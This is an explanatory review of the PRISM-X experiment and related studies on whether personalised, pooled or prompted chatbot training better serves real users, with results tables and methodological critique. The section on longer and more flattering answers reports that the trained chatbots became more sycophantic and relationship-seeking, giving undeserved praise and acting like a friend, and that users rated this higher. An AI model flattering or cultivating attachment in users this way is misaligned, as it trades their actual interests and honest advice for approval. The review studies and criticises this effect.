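The MaxMin experiments measured losses only for simulated minorities. To find out what pooling costs real people, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to PRISM, whose 1,500 participants had rated chatbot responses in 2023 and described themselves and the behaviour they wanted. About two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which:

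- a generic one, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- a pooled one, the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM labels
- a personal one, which learned from the same labels and also learned a representation of each participant
- a prompted one, a Llama model with no extra training that received a written description of the participant

Each participant had four rounds of conversation: on anything they liked, on their values, on a controversial subject and on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw one response from each chatbot and chose the best. They then talked to all four chatbots for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

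### How the personal model represents someone

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers before processing it. The personal model puts ten extra lists, which don't correspond to any real words, in front of the participant's message. It builds them by blending ten components that all participants share:

representation of person i = w₁(i) × V₁ + w₂(i) × V₂ + … + w₁₀(i) × V₁₀

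Each component V is a block of ten lists. Training fits the components to everyone's labels but fits the weights w(i) only to person i's labels, so the model stores only ten weights about each person.

Training uses the DPO loss twice for every label:

loss = ½ × DPO loss with the person's own representation + ½ × DPO loss with a generic representation

Suppose a user keeps choosing blunt answers over tactful ones. The first half of the loss falls if the user's representation makes blunt answers more probable, so training shifts the user's weights towards components that do this. The second half treats the same label as if it came from an anonymous user, which fits the model to general preferences and gives it a default setting for unknown users.

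### What participants preferred

| Chatbot | First choice after one response | Rating compared with generic | The same, with length held constant | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personal training added only 1.46 points out of 100, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 2.8. When participants ranked the chatbots after the full conversations, they placed the personal one above the pooled one 51% of the time.

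Even the 1.46-point gap may be an overestimate. Technical failures sometimes left a chatbot unable to answer, and the pooled chatbot had the most failures. The main analysis adjusts for these failures statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every round that contained a failure, the gap shrank to 0.68 points.

The personal chatbot's advantage in first choices was more consistent. Under both approaches, the odds of choosing its response were about 12% higher than the odds of choosing the pooled chatbot's, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant.

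### Longer and more flattering answers

Training on PRISM's labels made responses longer. First responses averaged about 355 characters for the personal and pooled chatbots, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being the participant's first choice.

With length held constant, the pooled chatbot lost its advantage over the generic one in first choices, while the personal chatbot kept a small advantage. The ratings gap between the two halved, to 0.72 points. This adjustment may overcorrect, because it uses the length of the whole conversation and people may talk longer with a chatbot they like. First responses avoid that problem because the participant had not yet replied.

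The two trained chatbots also became more sycophantic, agreeing too readily and giving undeserved praise. GPT-5.4 scored all the conversations from 1 to 10, and the trained chatbots averaged 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes claiming shared experiences and acting like a friend. The personal chatbot had the highest average on both.

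Among responses of equal length that scored the same on the other traits, each additional point of sycophancy went with a participant rating 2.25 points higher. The half-point rise in sycophancy therefore corresponds to about 1.1 rating points, nearly as much as the gain from personal over pooled training. The trained chatbots also gave more specific answers, and specificity predicted ratings more strongly than any other trait. But a rating given minutes after a conversation can't show whether agreement was good for the person. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic chatbots make people behave less helpfully towards others.

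### Why a small gain doesn't prove a small loss

Kirk and colleagues found no sign of a "diversity alignment tax", in which a chatbot trained on contradictory demands suits everyone a little worse. They suggest that most users benefit from preferences they share, and the pooled chatbot's clear lead over the generic one supports this. However, the gap between personal and pooled training measures only what this method of personalisation recovered, so pooling may lose more than the gap shows.

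The method had little data to learn from for each person. PRISM's participants held an average of just over five conversations each. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising chatbots, counts about 19.5 comparisons per person in PRISM and as few as ten for some people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reports a median of 22 after filtering the data for prompts and pairs where personal taste is likely to matter. Only a few of these will bear on any one trait. If someone chooses the warmer response 65% of the time, and only five of their pairs differ in warmth, most of those five choices will favour the less warm response 24% of the time.

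A larger model, or one with more than ten weights per person, might have made better use of the labels. The responses also limited the result, because the chatbots in PRISM leaned towards similar values and gave participants few chances to show that they wanted something different. The instructions kept responses to about 50 words in both the original data and the new experiment, so length, the most common reason for disagreement in MultiPref, could matter much less here.

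Participants wrote their own messages, which revealed a lot about them. Someone who asks which prayer might help with grief probably wants a religious answer, and a pooled model can learn this from other people who asked similar questions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may explain the small gap, especially if people returned to the subjects they had raised two years earlier. If so, the gap would be larger when a religious and a secular user both write only "I'm struggling with a loss".

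An average over 530 people can also hide a large loss to a small group. Only eight of the returning participants were Muslim, nine were Jewish, and 14 came from Asia. If personal training had given each Muslim participant a 20-point gain and no one else any, the average gain would have been 0.3 points. Even if those eight were analyzed separately, a ten-point gain could be chance, because with four rounds each, the difference between two chatbots has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The paper breaks the results down by subject of conversation, not by demographic group. The experiment also can't show how pooling affects users from communities that the training data left out, because all the participants had contributed labels to the pooled model.

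The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the gain. The personal and pooled chatbots differed in their training procedure as well as in whether they had information about the participant. Giving some participants a chatbot with another person's ten weights would have separated these two effects. If they had liked it as much as the one with their own weights, those weights would have contributed nothing to the gain.

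### The argument for personal models

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling produces "preference mediocrity", meaning a chatbot that suits almost nobody well. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want nuance and caveats, a pooled model will learn to be direct. A user who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail would get a chatbot that goes against all three preferences.

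If three independent preferences each split 60–40, only 22% of people side with the majority on all three, and 6% side with the minority on all three. How much this matters depends on how strongly people care. PRISM-X's participants liked the pooled chatbot nearly as much as the personal one, so a large loss for most users seems unlikely, at least for short answers like those they saw.

Gârbacea's claim that pooled training treats all requests alike, whatever their context, is a weaker part of the argument. Gârbacea writes that an engineer fixing code and a student learning to program would get the same kind of explanation. But the two usually ask different questions, and a pooled model can respond to that difference because it receives the question. It can't learn that two people who send the same message want different answers.

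The paper also calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. Its evidence is that personalised models do 15–30% better on LaMP, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can reproduce a user's writing or ratings. PRISM-X doesn't settle the claim, because some people could be worse off despite a small average gain. A model with only 20 labels per person will get some people's preferences wrong, including those of people whom the pooled chatbot already suited.

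Gârbacea accepts that personalised chatbots could trap people in filter bubbles or manipulate them and proposes keeping the same safety limits for everyone. Those limits would have to cover sycophancy, which users reward and which rarely breaks ordinary safety rules.

### When GPT-4o played the participants

Developers often test personalisation on simulated users, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in each participant's place. They gave it the person's demographic traits, description of their values, and account of how a chatbot should behave. When GPT-4o was given the participant's actual conversations, it picked their favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. When it held the conversations itself, the figure fell to 32.3%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

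The simulation did much better on averages. In both versions, GPT-4o preferred the two trained chatbots to the other two. But when it judged the real conversations, it ranked the pooled chatbot above the personal one, so a simulated study could have reached the wrong answer to the main question. GPT-4o also avoided abortion, UK immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, topics that real participants raised and on which people are especially likely to want opposite answers.

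### Traits in place of the person

If a chatbot could infer what people want from their age, gender and education, developers would not need labels from each user. Kirk and colleagues tested a version of this idea with the prompted chatbot. For some participants, the prompt included only their demographic traits. For others, it also included their stated preferences and a summary of their past choices written by GPT-4o. They report average ratings of 52 for the demographic version, 59 for the version with summaries and 65 for personal training.

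The first two figures conflict with the paper's regression. In the regression, prompt type made a difference of only 0.9 points, which was not significant. Model size made a difference of 6.0 points, and participants preferred the 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion-parameter one. The averages of 52 and 59 fit the two model sizes much better than the two prompts, which suggests a labelling mistake.

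The prompted chatbots also wrote the shortest responses. With length held constant, they did about as well as the generic chatbot in first choices and rankings, though they still trailed by two points in ratings. The experiment gives little reason to think that demographic prompts mislead a chatbot, but it showed no benefit from them either. This is unsurprising, because a prompt might describe a man as between 55 and 64, retired and unmarried, with a vocational education, and those details are little help in predicting whether he wants a blunt answer. Kirk and colleagues add that better prompts and stronger models would probably improve the results.

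The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In the lynching conversation in DICES, 16 of 23 Black annotators and nine of 25 White annotators rated the reply unsafe. Predicting "unsafe" for every Black annotator and the opposite for every White one would be right for 32 of the 48, compared with 25 for predicting "unsafe" for everyone. Race improves the prediction, but predicting from race is still wrong for a third of these annotators, even though the gap between the groups is unusually wide in this conversation.

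In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic traits improve predictions for individual annotators when a model already has some of their labels. They used 111,780 judgments of whether online comments were toxic, from 5,002 Americans who had each labelled about 22 comments. Their basic model had a separate final layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly shuffled annotators between the groups.

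The real groups predicted no better than the shuffled ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the score for men was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with shuffled ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. The researchers note that they tested one trait at a time and that combinations might do better. The result also doesn't rule out that traits help when a model has no labels from a person.

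In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES-350. They gave it either the text alone or the text plus four demographic traits of the annotator (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. For annotators whose other ratings were in the training data, the traits improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more, but adding the traits to the ID made no difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

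The researchers found that traits had seemed to help mainly because of annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can associate her personal habits with it. For people whose profile many others shared, the traits brought no consistent gain. DICES did contain differences between groups, but the model could not use them to make useful predictions about new people.

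Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion, partly from the same toxicity data as the 2023 study. They argue that the earlier model had too few labels per person to train its separate layers. Their model combines traits such as education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality into one representation. Training moves the representations of annotators closer together when they gave a text the same label and further apart when they disagreed. On hate speech, the model scored 0.725 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate layer for each annotator and 0.415 for one with only the text.

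Much of that advantage depends on the text encoder. With RoBERTa instead, the text-only model scored 0.702 on hate speech and the model with traits scored 0.710. On toxicity, traits still raised the score from 0.613 to 0.645. But Zhang and Çöltekin split their data by text, so most annotators appeared in both training and testing, and a detailed profile could again have identified an individual annotator. Shuffling the profiles or testing on new annotators would have settled this, but they did neither. They also found that annotators with the same education or politics had similar representations, but the model computes these representations from the traits, so the similarity would be likely even if the traits had no bearing on labels.

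Developers will learn more about what a particular person wants from even a few of that person's own choices than from a demographic profile.

### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

After the experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how useful six kinds of personalisation would be, how comfortable they would feel with each, and how much control each would leave them. The table averages the three answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

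| What the chatbot learns from | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the person writes | 76 |
| The person's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic traits | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

Participants preferred methods that use what they deliberately tell a chatbot. Chat history scored 71 for usefulness but 58 for control. These participants had twice volunteered for research on chatbots, so the general public may be more wary.

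Personal training relies on ratings, one of the two sources that survey respondents found most acceptable. The survey question described that source only as learning from how people rated or ranked answers, without mentioning that the result would be ten weights. People can't read or correct those weights as they can their own written instructions.
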